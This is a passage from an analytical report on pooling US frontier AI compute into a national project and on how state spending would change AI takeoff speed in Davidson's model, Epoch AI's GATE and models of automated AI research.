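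The notes to AI 2027 describe the same difficulty in China. The merged Chinese project has several kinds of chips, so its training code is slower, more complicated and more likely to fail. The AI Futures Project calls this mostly a matter of effort and testing, and in the story a stolen American AI helps engineers nearly close the gap within about a month. Without the AI, engineers would probably need much longer, because they would have to rewrite and test software that each company has spent years fitting to its own machines.

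Distance also limits the gain, because a merger does not create a larger data center. Project Rainier, the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 8 percent of what the five companies were using. A merged project could train a model on one campus, generate training data on another and run experiments on a third. In the fictional scenario AI 2027, Chinese companies do this within about half a year. A single training run much larger than any company's would still need very fast links between campuses.

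Such links make model weights easier to steal. The weights are large files, about 10 terabytes for the most advanced AI in the AI 2027 scenario, so the simplest defence is to cut a data center's fast outside connections. But sites that train one model together must exchange weights constantly. In the scenario, the leading company closes most of its connections but keeps those between training sites, with extra monitoring and encryption. A real project would have to decide which connections to keep at every building it took over, including many not designed to withstand foreign intelligence services. It would also have to vet the staff who run them.

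### Contracts, antitrust law and staff

OpenAI and Anthropic rent their compute, often under contracts of about five years. A merger would transfer the right to use the chips only if the contracts allowed it or the owners agreed. Anthropic may also be unable to move some of the compute attributed to it to research, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft use those chips to run Anthropic's models for their own customers. Epoch AI estimates that this takes about 10 percent of the compute it attributes to Anthropic.

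The project would also have to pay for what it took from companies. Epoch AI estimates that Meta was paying roughly $1.20 to $1.50 an hour for each H100-equivalent in its long-term cloud contracts of late 2025. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 Nvidia chips, or about $4.50 an hour for each H100-equivalent. The deals may differ in length and in what they include.

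At those prices, renting the 4.4 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI's four rivals were using at the end of 2025 would cost between about $50 billion and $170 billion a year. The upper figure exceeds the $128 billion that would match the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, even though renting would add no new chips. In AI 2027, the companies accept nominal payments, which avoids most of this cost.

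American antitrust law forbids mergers that may substantially reduce competition, and combining the five largest frontier developers would remove most of the competition in frontier AI. A president who wanted the merger could tell federal lawyers not to object. But state attorneys general could still sue, and European regulators could investigate because the companies sell in Europe. Congress could exempt the merger, but that would take time and votes.

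A government might avoid a formal merger by moving people and technology, as companies have done. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a licensing deal that also brought back Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. In June 2026 he announced that he was leaving Google again, this time for OpenAI, according to the website Live in the Future.

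A merged project could keep the companies' chips but still lose researchers, who can resign. California, where most of the companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and the board reinstated him within days. Researchers who objected to working for the government, or for a former rival, could make a similar threat. If every large American developer had joined the project, they would have fewer places to go, but they could still leave for universities, new companies or other countries.

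### Shared research and independent bets

Rival companies keep many of their best methods secret. A merged project could combine one company's training techniques with another's cheaper way of running models, and its researchers would not have to rediscover what colleagues already knew.

How much this adds depends on how much the leader learns from its rivals anyway, through published papers, departing staff and the study of competing products. Suppose the leader's own research counts as 1 and its rivals together do 2.5 times as much, in line with the five companies' compute. If the leader already benefits from a fraction s of the rivals' work, the merger multiplies the research it can use by

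**3.5 / (1 + 2.5s).**

If the leader learns nothing from its rivals, s is zero and the gain is the full 3.5. If it already picks up a fifth of their findings, the gain falls to 2.3, and if it picks up half, to 1.6. Nobody has measured s for frontier AI, but staff often move between companies, which suggests that it is well above zero. The 3.5 figure therefore probably overstates the gain in research, though it still applies to the size of a training run.

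Most of the benefit of ending duplicated training runs is already counted in the multiplier, which assumes that the project trains one very large model instead of the five smaller ones that five companies would have trained. Ending duplicated experiments would be a more distinct saving. Rival companies probably repeat many of each other's tests, and Epoch AI found that most of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other research, not to the final training runs.

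In 1987, 14 American chip makers that were losing ground to Japan formed Sematech, an organisation for joint research. They did not merge, and continued to design and sell competing chips. Congress gave Sematech nearly $1 billion, according to Lawfare. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow later found that members had cut their own research spending by about $300 million a year, which is consistent with less duplicated work. AI developers could copy this arrangement, but they would gain little compute, because each would keep its own machines.

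A full merger also reduces the number of independent attempts at a breakthrough. Suppose five companies pursue different ideas and each has a 20 percent chance of a breakthrough in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. A merged project that put everything into one idea would need a 67 percent chance of success to do as well. More compute might improve its odds, but only if the idea is sound.

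The history of the Transformer shows the value of having more than one company. Google's researchers published the design in 2017, but OpenAI scaled it up faster, in its GPT models. If one organisation had employed both groups, a single set of managers would have decided how much compute to use for scaling it.

The more the companies duplicate one another's work, the more waste a merger removes and the less variety it loses. Frontier developers all use large Transformer-based models and similar training methods, so for the next larger model the savings probably outweigh the lost variety. That could change if progress came to depend on a new kind of system.

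A project director could keep a variety of approaches by funding several competing teams, much as the Manhattan Project pursued several ways of making bomb material at once. But splitting the pooled compute equally among five teams would give each about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, less than OpenAI had on its own.

### Pooling in practice

China has gone furthest in connecting compute that different organisations own. In February 2022 its government launched "East Data, West Computing", a programme of eight hubs and ten data-center clusters that moves computing work towards western provinces, where land and electricity are cheaper. Reuters reported in July 2025 that officials were planning a network through which data centers could sell unused capacity, after some had been running at 20 to 30 percent of capacity. Officials aimed to connect public computing centers across the country by 2028,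 and one obstacle was that the centers used a mixture of Nvidia and Huawei chips.

Such a network is closer to a market than to the single Chinese project in AI 2027. It can increase the supply of compute by putting idle chips to use. It does not require Alibaba or Tencent to hand over their chips, and a developer that wanted to do a frontier training run would still have to combine compute from scattered data centers.

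In the United States, companies lend the government a small amount of compute and keep control of the rest. Spread over one year, the credits they pledged to the Genesis Mission would buy less than 2 percent of the compute that the five largest developers were using at the end of 2025. The Energy Department's planned machines would also be separate from one another. According to CSET (2025), the largest Argonne system uses Nvidia chips, one at Oak Ridge uses AMD chips, and one at Los Alamos will run classified simulations of nuclear weapons.

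Companies have moved far more compute among themselves. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to rent all of its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 had about 280,000 H100-equivalents, equal to almost a quarter of the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. SpaceX, which owns the rival developer SpaceXAI, later agreed to rent chips to Google and to a smaller developer, Reflection AI.

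These deals show that a company can take over a rival's data center without a merger, at least when the chips suit the company's software. Anthropic already used Nvidia hardware, so the Memphis site fitted its existing mix of chips. SpaceX was willing to supply its competitors in return for billions of dollars a year.

Completed mergers are limited precedents for a national project. SpaceX acquired xAI, now called SpaceXAI, and then the coding company Cursor, whose team now develops models with SpaceXAI's. Neither purchase combined two of the five largest developers. The closest precedent is Google's merger of DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, in April 2023. The combined group announced its first Gemini model that December. But both teams already had the same owner and used the same kinds of chips, so Google avoided most of the difficulties a government would face.

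No merger of rival frontier developers was under way by December 2026.

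## State spending in models driven by compute investment

Better AI speeds up research and raises the income that pays for more chips. Counting the years of compute growth that a merger or spending programme saves leaves out this feedback. Two published models include it, Davidson's (2023) and Epoch AI's GATE (2025). Neither includes a government, so the only way to estimate a government's effect is to change the parameters it could influence.

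### How Davidson's model works

Davidson breaks the effective compute of the largest training run into three quantities:

**effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run.**

The quantities multiply, so their growth rates add. The model treats the dollars as the product of the world's yearly spending on chips and the share of the world's computing that the largest run uses. A government can raise the spending by buying chips and the share by merging companies.

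More effective compute lets AI do more tasks. In his central case, AI could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks after a training run of 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and all of them after a run of 10³⁶ FLOP. The evidence for this 10,000-fold gap is weak. The improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 suggests a gap of about five orders of magnitude, and the relation between brain size and IQ in people suggests two or fewer. He considers anything from one to eight possible.

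Spending follows its existing trend until AI could readily automate 6 percent of tasks. Companies, investors and governments then recognize AI's value and raise spending faster, up to a ceiling. Meanwhile, AI automates more of the economy, which raises GDP and therefore the money available for chips. It also automates more of the research.

The simplest version of Davidson's model gives a takeoff of eight years. Treating bottlenecks more carefully lengthens it to 12 years, and adding AI automation then shortens it to five. Davidson also ran 10,000 simulations with varied parameters, and the median takeoff was about three years.

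The model's longer documentation, his *Takeoff speeds report*, estimates that once AI has automated about 25 percent of cognitive tasks, it adds more to the growth of research than rising human investment does. For growth in spending on chips, the threshold is about 45 percent. Government money would therefore matter most early in takeoff, before AI provides most of the growth.

### The parameters a state would change

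Davidson uses continuous growth rates. The table gives the equivalent yearly increases after investors wake up.

| Parameter | Best guess | Plausible range | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| World spending on chips | 25% a year | 11–49% | 10% of world product |
| Largest run's share of the world's compute | 2- to 3-fold a year | 1.8-fold to 100-fold | About 10% |
| Spending on hardware research | 19% a year | 8–42% | 1–3% of world product |

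World product is the combined GDP of all countries. The two figures in the middle row differ because Davidson describes the share as tripling each year but uses a rate of about a doubling in his calculations. Together, the ceilings on spending and on the share let a single training run use up to about 1 percent of world product.

Davidson derives a ceiling on chip spending from a comparison with wages. People earn roughly 60 percent of GDP by working, and if AI did similar work, a similar share might go to renting chips. He lowers this to 10 percent to allow for other costs. He puts world product at about $100 trillion, so the ceiling is $10 trillion a year. That is nearly a third of US GDP in 2026, so the United States could reach it alone only by spending at roughly the scale of the Second World War. Private AI investment was almost $1 trillion a year, about a tenth of the ceiling.

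The *Takeoff speeds report* also uses wartime production to set the growth rate. Davidson averages rough ranges based on the growth of munitions output in the Second World War, the revenue growth of the chip maker TSMC, and the time needed to build a chip factory. He gives munitions less weight than their record suggests because many car and machinery plants could switch to making weapons, whereas he doubts that other factories could switch to making advanced chips.

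This choice matters for a state project because he assumes that after the wake-up, chip supply is limited by production, not by willingness to pay. The best guess of 25 percent already assumes maximum effort, so a government that only added money would not raise it. The government would have to make factories expand faster than eager private customers could.

Capital spending by the five largest cloud companies grew by about 70 percent a year from 2023 to 2026, well above the top of the range Davidson assumed. The comparison is loose, because his figure covers all chips and because AI has grown partly by taking capacity from other products.

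A government can more easily change the share of the world's compute that goes to one training run. In 2022 Davidson estimated that this share could rise by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and he expected the possible increase to shrink to a factor of 10 to 100 by 2030. The world had 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which could perform about 6×10²⁹ FLOP in a year at full speed. A training run that used a tenth of that would have roughly 125 times the compute of Grok 4, so the share could still rise by a factor of about 100.

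His example of a very fast takeoff resembles a national project. In it, one large buyer arranges to take most of TSMC's or Nvidia's output for a year and trains a model with 100 times the compute of any earlier model. Berg and Ho's project would be larger, at about 400 times the compute of Grok 4.

Research money has an unusually large effect in this model. Each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research doubles FLOP per dollar about five times. Suppose the yearly research budget is $80 billion and has been growing by 5 percent a year. Cumulative spending is then about 20 times the yearly budget, or $1.6 trillion, and also grows by 5 percent a year. If a government doubled the budget, at a cost of only a quarter of one percent of US GDP, cumulative spending would grow by 10 percent in the next year and FLOP per dollar would improve about twice as fast.

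That result is too optimistic to take literally. Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, and part of the money would go into higher salaries, as Goolsbee found for federal research. New chip designs also take years to reach factories. Still, Davidson worries that his model is too cautious, because it raises the growth rate of research spending but does not allow a one-time jump. He finds that without a jump, hardware progress takes more than ten years to reach its new pace. Research spending can grow fast for years, as it did for American space research, which grew about 43 percent a year from 1954 to 1966, though from a small base.

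### Spending compared with the difficulty gap

Davidson tested which assumptions matter most by moving one parameter at a time from a value that slows takeoff to one that speeds it up. The compute needed to automate all tasks had the largest effect, followed by the gap between that amount and the compute needed to automate 20 percent of tasks, the penalty for putting more researchers on a problem, and the returns to software research. None of the seven most important parameters sets how fast spending grows or how high it can go.

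The ceiling on chip spending matters little because AI usually automates all cognitive tasks in the simulation before spending reaches it. How fast spending grows does affect the date of full automation. Davidson compares his results with Bio Anchors, an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra in which spending on the largest training run levels off much sooner. His faster spending growth brings full automation forward by about two years, while AI's help with research and the economy brings it forward by about six.

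A rough calculation with the simplest version of his model shows how much more the gap matters. Effective compute grows by 0.7 factors of ten a year while the largest run's share of the world's chips is rising, and by 0.4 once the share reaches its limit. If the share can rise tenfold, that covers one of the four factors of ten in the gap. The other three take 3 / 0.4 = 7.5 years, which he rounds to eight. The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves out AI automation.

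| Assumption | Slow value | Best guess | Fast value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gap | 8 factors of ten: 17.5 years | 4 factors: 7.5 years | 1 factor: 1.4 years |
| Growth of chip spending | 11% a year: 8.6 years | 25%: 7.5 years | 49%: 6.3 years |
| Room to raise the share | None: 10 years | Tenfold: 7.5 years | Hundredfold: 5.7 years |

Varying chip spending across Davidson's whole range changes takeoff by a little over two years, while varying the gap changes it by 16 years. The effect of raising the share as far as possible falls between these two, which suggests that pooling compute would affect takeoff more than a larger budget for new chips.

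Spending matters much more if the gap is small. If the gap is 100-fold and the share can also rise 100-fold, a government that pooled enough compute could cross the whole gap in one training run, while companies raising the share at Davidson's rate would need about three years. Most of his simulated takeoffs of less than a year combine a small gap with plenty of room to raise the share.

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers run Davidson's model online with their own parameters. Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations for Davidson's report.

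### Why the date of a jump matters

Suppose the gap is a factor of 10,000 and effective compute grows tenfold a year, so takeoff lasts four years. Let year 0 be when takeoff would start without government action.

If a government produces a tenfold jump inside the gap, it covers one of the four factors of ten at once, and takeoff lasts three years. If it produces the same jump a year before the gap, AI reaches both the 20 percent mark and full automation a year early, so takeoff still lasts four years.

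A ceiling on spending changes the result. Suppose that spending grows 2.5-fold a year and that software and better chips contribute another fourfold, for a total of tenfold. If the early jump takes spending to the ceiling, only the fourfold growth remains. That is 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, so a gap of four orders of magnitude takes 4 / 0.6 = 6.7 years to close.

The government did not slow progress by 2.7 years, because companies would have reached the same ceiling without it. If the ceiling is ten times the spending of year −1, companies reach it in the middle of year 1. They then have 2.5 factors of ten still to cover, which takes another 4.2 years.

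| Case | Takeoff starts | Takeoff ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jump, no ceiling | Year 0 | Year 4 | 4 years |
| Jump inside the gap, no ceiling | Year 0 | Year 3 | 3 years |
| Jump a year before the gap, no ceiling | Year −1 | Year 3 | 4 years |
| No jump, spending reaches the ceiling by itself | Year 0 | Year 5.7 | 5.7 years |
| Jump to the ceiling a year before the gap | Year −1 | Year 5.7 | 6.7 years |

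If the spending ceiling stays the same, the jump makes takeoff start a year earlier but end at the same time. As long as software and chips improve at fixed rates, a government can make takeoff end earlier only by raising the ceiling above the level companies would reach anyway. A ceiling ten times higher would let takeoff end in year 4 instead of year 5.7. Once AI helps with research, an earlier start also brings that help sooner, so takeoff would end somewhat earlier whether or not the ceiling rises.

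The *Takeoff speeds report* therefore concludes that scaling up training runs before AI becomes very capable would make takeoff more gradual, by leaving less room for a sudden jump later. Davidson does not recommend scaling up on that ground alone, because larger runs might also draw the attention of investors and governments. That could bring advanced AI forward by many years and leave less time for safety research.

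Whether a government that acted in 2027 would do so before the gap or inside it depends on unsettled estimates. If algorithms have become 3.5 times as efficient every year since 2020, Grok 4's training run was equivalent to about 2.6×10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, or 1/380 of what Davidson thinks the 20 percent mark requires. If effective compute grows 14-fold a year, the largest run would reach the mark around autumn 2027. Davidson assumes that software improves much more slowly, doubling in efficiency every 2.5 years, which would delay the mark until about the start of 2032.

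Davidson also ran simulations in which the median requirement for full automation is 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶. If the gap were then three orders of magnitude, the mark would be 10²⁸ FLOP, which Grok 4 would already have passed. In that case, a merger in 2027 would shorten takeoff, while under his central assumptions it would mostly make takeoff start earlier.

Buying chips early also means missing later hardware improvements. Golub, an economist who reviewed Epoch AI's GATE model, points out that better hardware helps only newly installed machines, while better software helps every machine in use. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing each year as the year before, as Berg and Ho assume, a government that buys chips two years before it needs them gets about 40 percent less computing for its money. It would still benefit from all the software progress in the meantime.

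### GATE and the case for enormous spending

The growth of spending is an assumption in Davidson's model but a result in *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's "Growth and AI Transition Endogenous" model. In GATE, investment pays for effective compute, which developers use to train and run AI. More training lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and more running capacity lets it do them in larger quantities. This raises output, and the economy can reinvest part of the increase in AI.

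GATE sets each year's investment to maximize the value of consumption over time, giving more weight to near-term consumption. Money invested in AI cannot be spent on consumption today, so the investment has to pay for itself through higher consumption later. GATE also includes adjustment costs, which make each new unit of capacity more expensive when investment grows very quickly.

GATE therefore has no spending growth rate or ceiling for a state to change. It takes the size of the difficulty gap as a technical assumption, which helps determine the recommended spending. If automating more tasks takes far more compute, the same investment brings less extra consumption. In Davidson's model, by contrast, the difficulty gap and spending are competing explanations of how long takeoff lasts.

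Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that the optimal AI investment for 2025 in GATE simulations was $25 trillion. That is 50 times the total pledged for Stargate and between a fifth and a quarter of world product, or about as much as the world invests in a year in assets of all kinds.

| Spending | Share |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% of US GDP |
| Private AI investment, 2026 | About 1% of world product |
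| Davidson's ceiling on chip spending | 10% of world product |
| US defence, fiscal 1942 | About 18% of US GDP |
| *GATE*'s best AI investment for 2025 | 20–25% of world product |
| US defence, 1944 | 37.8% of US GDP |

Even a US programme of 5 percent of GDP, or $1.6 trillion a year, would supply only about 6 percent of GATE's recommended global investment. To match the recommended share of GDP, the United States would have to spend $6 trillion to $8 trillion a year. As a share of GDP, that is less than the country spent on defence in 1944 but far more than Congress has spent on any peacetime programme.

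Supporters of a national project could use this result to argue that private companies invest much too little. A company pays the full cost of a data center, but much of the benefit goes to its customers and to rivals that copy its methods, so it has reason to invest less than would be best for everyone. Governments commonly subsidize research for this reason. Investors also hold back because they do not know how much compute full automation needs or whether it is possible with current methods. A government would not know either, so if it invested more, the public would bear the risk that private investors avoided.

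The model's recommended investment is 25 times actual private investment, which may also mean that the model is missing something. Epoch AI accepts that no single model can capture every bottleneck, but warns that adding bottlenecks until the results look moderate could build the desired answer into the model. Instead, its simulations led it to think that explosive economic growth could happen in more circumstances than it had expected.

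The size of the hardware industry is a reason to doubt the $25 trillion as a spending plan. The recommended sum is about 480 times the $52 billion that the four main designers of AI chips spent on components in 2025. The model's adjustment costs make fast expansion expensive, but memory makers and ASML could not have expanded on that scale in a year at any price. The result is better evidence about the value of advanced AI, if the model's assumptions hold, than about how much a government should spend.

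### Supply limits, war and politics

Neither model separates the steps of making chips, such as memory and packaging. Davidson uses one growth rate for all of them and ignores how a surge in demand would raise chip prices. He also leaves out the supply of training data and delays in putting AI to use. These omissions probably make his takeoffs too short on average, and he lengthens his estimates by about 30 percent to allow for some of them.

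Davidson describes his treatment of spending as "hacky", because the model does not represent why anyone invests. Everyone starts increasing investment faster when AI could automate 6 percent of tasks, whatever governments have decided. In practice, a government may act years before that point, out of fear of a rival, or long after it. It may also spend heavily on one input and neglect another, such as by funding a large construction project with too few researchers, whereas in Davidson's simulations fast growth in chip spending usually comes with fast growth in research spending.

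GATE's planner invests for the whole economy. The model has no rival countries, so it leaves out spending to stay ahead of an enemy. It also leaves out any restraint due to the technology's dangers. Its predictions are least reliable near the end of takeoff. Training has value in the model mainly because it raises the share of tasks that AI can do, so spending on training falls to zero once AI can do them all, whereas a government racing for AI far beyond human ability would have strong reason to keep spending.

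If a war over Taiwan stopped chip production, neither spending nor better chip designs could increase the world's computing power, because both depend on making new chips. In the simplest version of Davidson's model, pooling existing compute could still supply one factor of ten. Software would have to supply the remaining three factors of ten, which would take about 22 years at Davidson's best-guess rate of software progress, or 5.5 years if algorithms kept improving 3.5-fold a year.

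## State spending in models driven by automated research

In Davidson's model and GATE, AI helps with research, but much of the progress comes from growing spending on chips. Other models focus on a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software, become better researchers as a result, and improve the software again. If that loop is strong enough, progress could continue on a fixed stock of chips, and a state that bought more would change little. But if every improvement needs more experiments, which run on chips, whoever controls the chips would control the pace.

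### How software progress feeds on itself

Researchers call AI that helps to build better AI "recursive self-improvement". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure its strength with three elasticities, each the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 percent:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort rises;
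- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve;
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable.

If the product of the three is above 1, progress speeds up even without more chips or staff, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. If it is below 1, each gain leads to a smaller one and the speed-up fades.

They put the elasticity of algorithms to research effort at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and estimate that multiplying training compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

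Recent progress seems to fall short of that threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9 percent per point. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to multiply research effort about tenfold.

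Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is too high, but they expect each further point to add more than the last. Two of them call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They write that the least certain elasticity is the one from AI capabilities to faster algorithmic progress.

### Where extra compute enters the loop

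A government that pooled compute could use it to train a more capable AI, to run more copies of an AI that does research, or to run more experiments.

A larger training run would raise capability directly. If a merger multiplied training compute by 2.5, the index would rise by 6.5 × ln 2.5, or about 6 points. If each point raises research effort by 9 percent, the better AI would multiply it by about 1.7. That figure is optimistic because it relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity.

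Training compute may matter even more if algorithms and hardware depend on each other. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms for the first stage of training had improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A is far ahead of T, a 2.5-fold rise in T raises capability 6.25-fold, because the larger run also benefits from existing algorithms that smaller runs could not fully use. Under this formula, better algorithms alone would soon stop helping. However, developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs only because their compute was growing, and a project with fixed compute might look for different ones.

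Running more AI researchers probably brings diminishing returns. In one METR experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. People achieve a 1 percent speed-up for about $2,500 of labour. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that can reach only the low apples, however long it runs.

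Developers are nevertheless spending much more on AI researchers than before. In an OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026), the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Over 250 working days, that would be $150,000, which is comparable to a salary. This spending is still small next to the cost of experiments. Dean expected a leading company in late 2027 to use about 6 percent of its compute to run AI researchers and 35 percent to run the experiments they design.

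### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project published its *AI Futures Model* at the end of December 2025 and used it for its forecasts in 2026. The model includes all of these uses of compute and divides progress into three stages.

In the first stage, AI takes over coding until one system can replace a project's whole coding staff. The model extends the trend in time horizon to estimate how much effective compute is needed to reach that point. In the second stage, AI catches up with the best human researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. In the third stage, AI does all the research and improves itself until it far exceeds people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

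Automated coding makes experiments quicker to set up, but the project still needs chips to run them, so further gains in coding matter less and less. Better research taste keeps helping because it gets more out of each experiment, so the group expects taste to drive any runaway progress.

Whether this feedback loop speeds up depends on whether AI's research taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20 percent longer than the one before in the median case. Each doubling would be faster than the last in 38 percent of the simulations, and in 17 percent the loop would be at least as strong as the group assumed for AI 2027. Progress can still continue in the other simulations, because the model also lets compute grow and coding improve. In some, the acceleration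 fades and AI reaches the final milestone only after the project has obtained more compute.

With the parameters preferred by Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, the model gives AI a 26 percent chance of going from full automation of coding to superintelligence in under a year. Lifland's own forecast is 30 percent, partly because AI researchers might switch to kinds of research that need fewer experiments, a possibility the model leaves out.

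### Forethought and the software intelligence explosion

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has focused on how AI progress could accelerate without any new chips, which it calls a software intelligence explosion. Once AI does the research, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If doubling the research effort then more than doubles the quality of the software, each round takes less time than the last. Tom Davidson's earlier model treats compute as the main driver of takeoff. He and Thomas Houlden later estimated that a software intelligence explosion would probably compress more than three years of ordinary AI progress into less than one.

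Davidson and Houlden's model holds compute fixed. A state could change the starting amount of hardware, but the model doesn't cover a project whose hardware keeps growing. The AI Futures Project considers this a weakness. It also objects that the model converts every improvement into a larger number of equivalent workers, when better judgement about experiments may be what matters.

A more recent model, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), has a similar limit because it explicitly leaves out shortages of training and experiment compute. It separates two benefits of better AI, which can do more research on the same chips and take over tasks that only people could do before. Models of this kind can show when AI labour would replace human labour, but a government deciding whether to buy chips also needs to know whether either kind of labour can replace experiments.

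### Can research labour replace experiments?

Better researchers may need less compute, because they can test ideas on small models, design experiments more carefully and drop bad ideas early. But some methods that work on small models fail on large ones, so researchers eventually have to run large tests.

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. If K is the compute available for research, L is research labour and R is the resulting research effort, then

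**R = [w × Kᵖ + (1 − w) × Lᵖ]^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ.**

The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute contributes when the two inputs are in balance. The substitution parameter σ sets how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and research speed has a ceiling however much labour the project adds. If σ is 1, the formula becomes R = Kʷ × L¹⁻ʷ, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas function.

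Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what each case means for a project with fixed chips. Besides σ and w, their result depends on φ, which is higher when past discoveries make new ones easier, and λ, which is below 1 when researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. Software progress becomes explosive if:

- φ + λ > 1, when σ is above 1;
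- φ + (1 − w)λ > 1, when σ equals 1;
- φ > 1, when σ is below 1.

With the invented values φ = 0.4, λ = 0.8 and w = 0.5, φ + λ is 1.2, which is enough for an explosion if labour and compute are substitutes. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the relevant sum is φ + λw, which is only 0.8 and falls short of the required 1. If labour and compute are complements, φ alone would have to exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without any AI.

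### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. They measured how much the companies increased compute per employee in response and got σ = 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

They then replaced compute with near-frontier experiments as an input. As models grow, a realistic experiment needs more compute, so a company with ten times as many chips may be able to run no more of these experiments than before. The price of one such experiment had risen relative to the price of labour, yet companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute. This version gives σ = −0.10. The model does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean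 that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

Both estimates rest on 27 yearly observations. The headcounts include non-research staff, and the data rely on many guesses about pay and chips. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. But Epoch AI later estimated that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and other work, and only 10 percent to final training runs.

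The assumption especially weakens the second estimate. If research compute is always a fixed fraction of training compute, then controlling for training compute also controls for research compute. The estimate then mostly reflects the relation between headcount, pay and chip prices, which is weak evidence of how companies trade experiments for people. The first estimate uses better data, but it counts an experiment on a small model in 2016 and one on a frontier model in 2024 as equivalent if they use the same amount of computation.

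Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that a developer could give randomly chosen teams extra staff or compute and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the people, twice the chips or both.

Spending gives some evidence about the weight w, because a company that spends sensibly should give each input a share of its budget equal to that input's contribution at the margin. Dean's forecast implies a weight of about 0.85 on experiments, if human pay is small by then. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 0.65 to 0.88, which its author Thomas Kwa describes as an educated guess. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, puts only 0.3 on physical inputs, based on labour's share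 of spending on research of all kinds rather than AI research in particular.

### What a merger would do to research speed

Suppose a merger multiplies the leading project's research compute by 2.5, as in the slowdown ending of AI 2027, and leaves its research labour unchanged. In the Cobb-Douglas case with a weight of 0.5 on compute, research becomes 2.5^0.5, or about 1.6, times as fast. With METR's range of weights, it becomes 1.8 to 2.2 times as fast. The speedup is the full 2.5 times if compute is the only bottleneck, and there is almost none if the project already has more chips than its researchers can use.

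METR reports that the AI Futures Project's median value for the substitution parameter is p = −0.15 (σ = 0.87), which makes labour and compute slight complements. The next table compares this with other values, assuming that the two inputs start in balance with a weight of 0.5 and that automation later multiplies research labour by 100. Each figure is a multiple of the research speed before the change.

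| σ | Basis | 100 times the labour, same compute | 2.5 times the compute, before automation | 2.5 times the compute, after automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, raw compute | 35 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 1 | METR | 10 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.87 | AI Futures Project | 6.8 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | Illustration | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Near 0 | Whitfill and Wu, frontier experiments | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |

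The value of σ matters little before automation unless it is very low, but afterwards it largely determines how much extra labour and compute speed up research. If labour can replace experiments, a hundredfold rise in AI labour makes research 35 times as fast, and extra chips barely help. If it cannot, experiments hold back most of that labour, and a merger speeds up research nearly in proportion to the compute it adds.

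The assumption that labour and compute start in balance could be wrong, because developers' compute has grown faster than their staff for years. If chips are already plentiful relative to researchers, a merger today would help less than shown in the table, and the first wave of AI researchers would help more.

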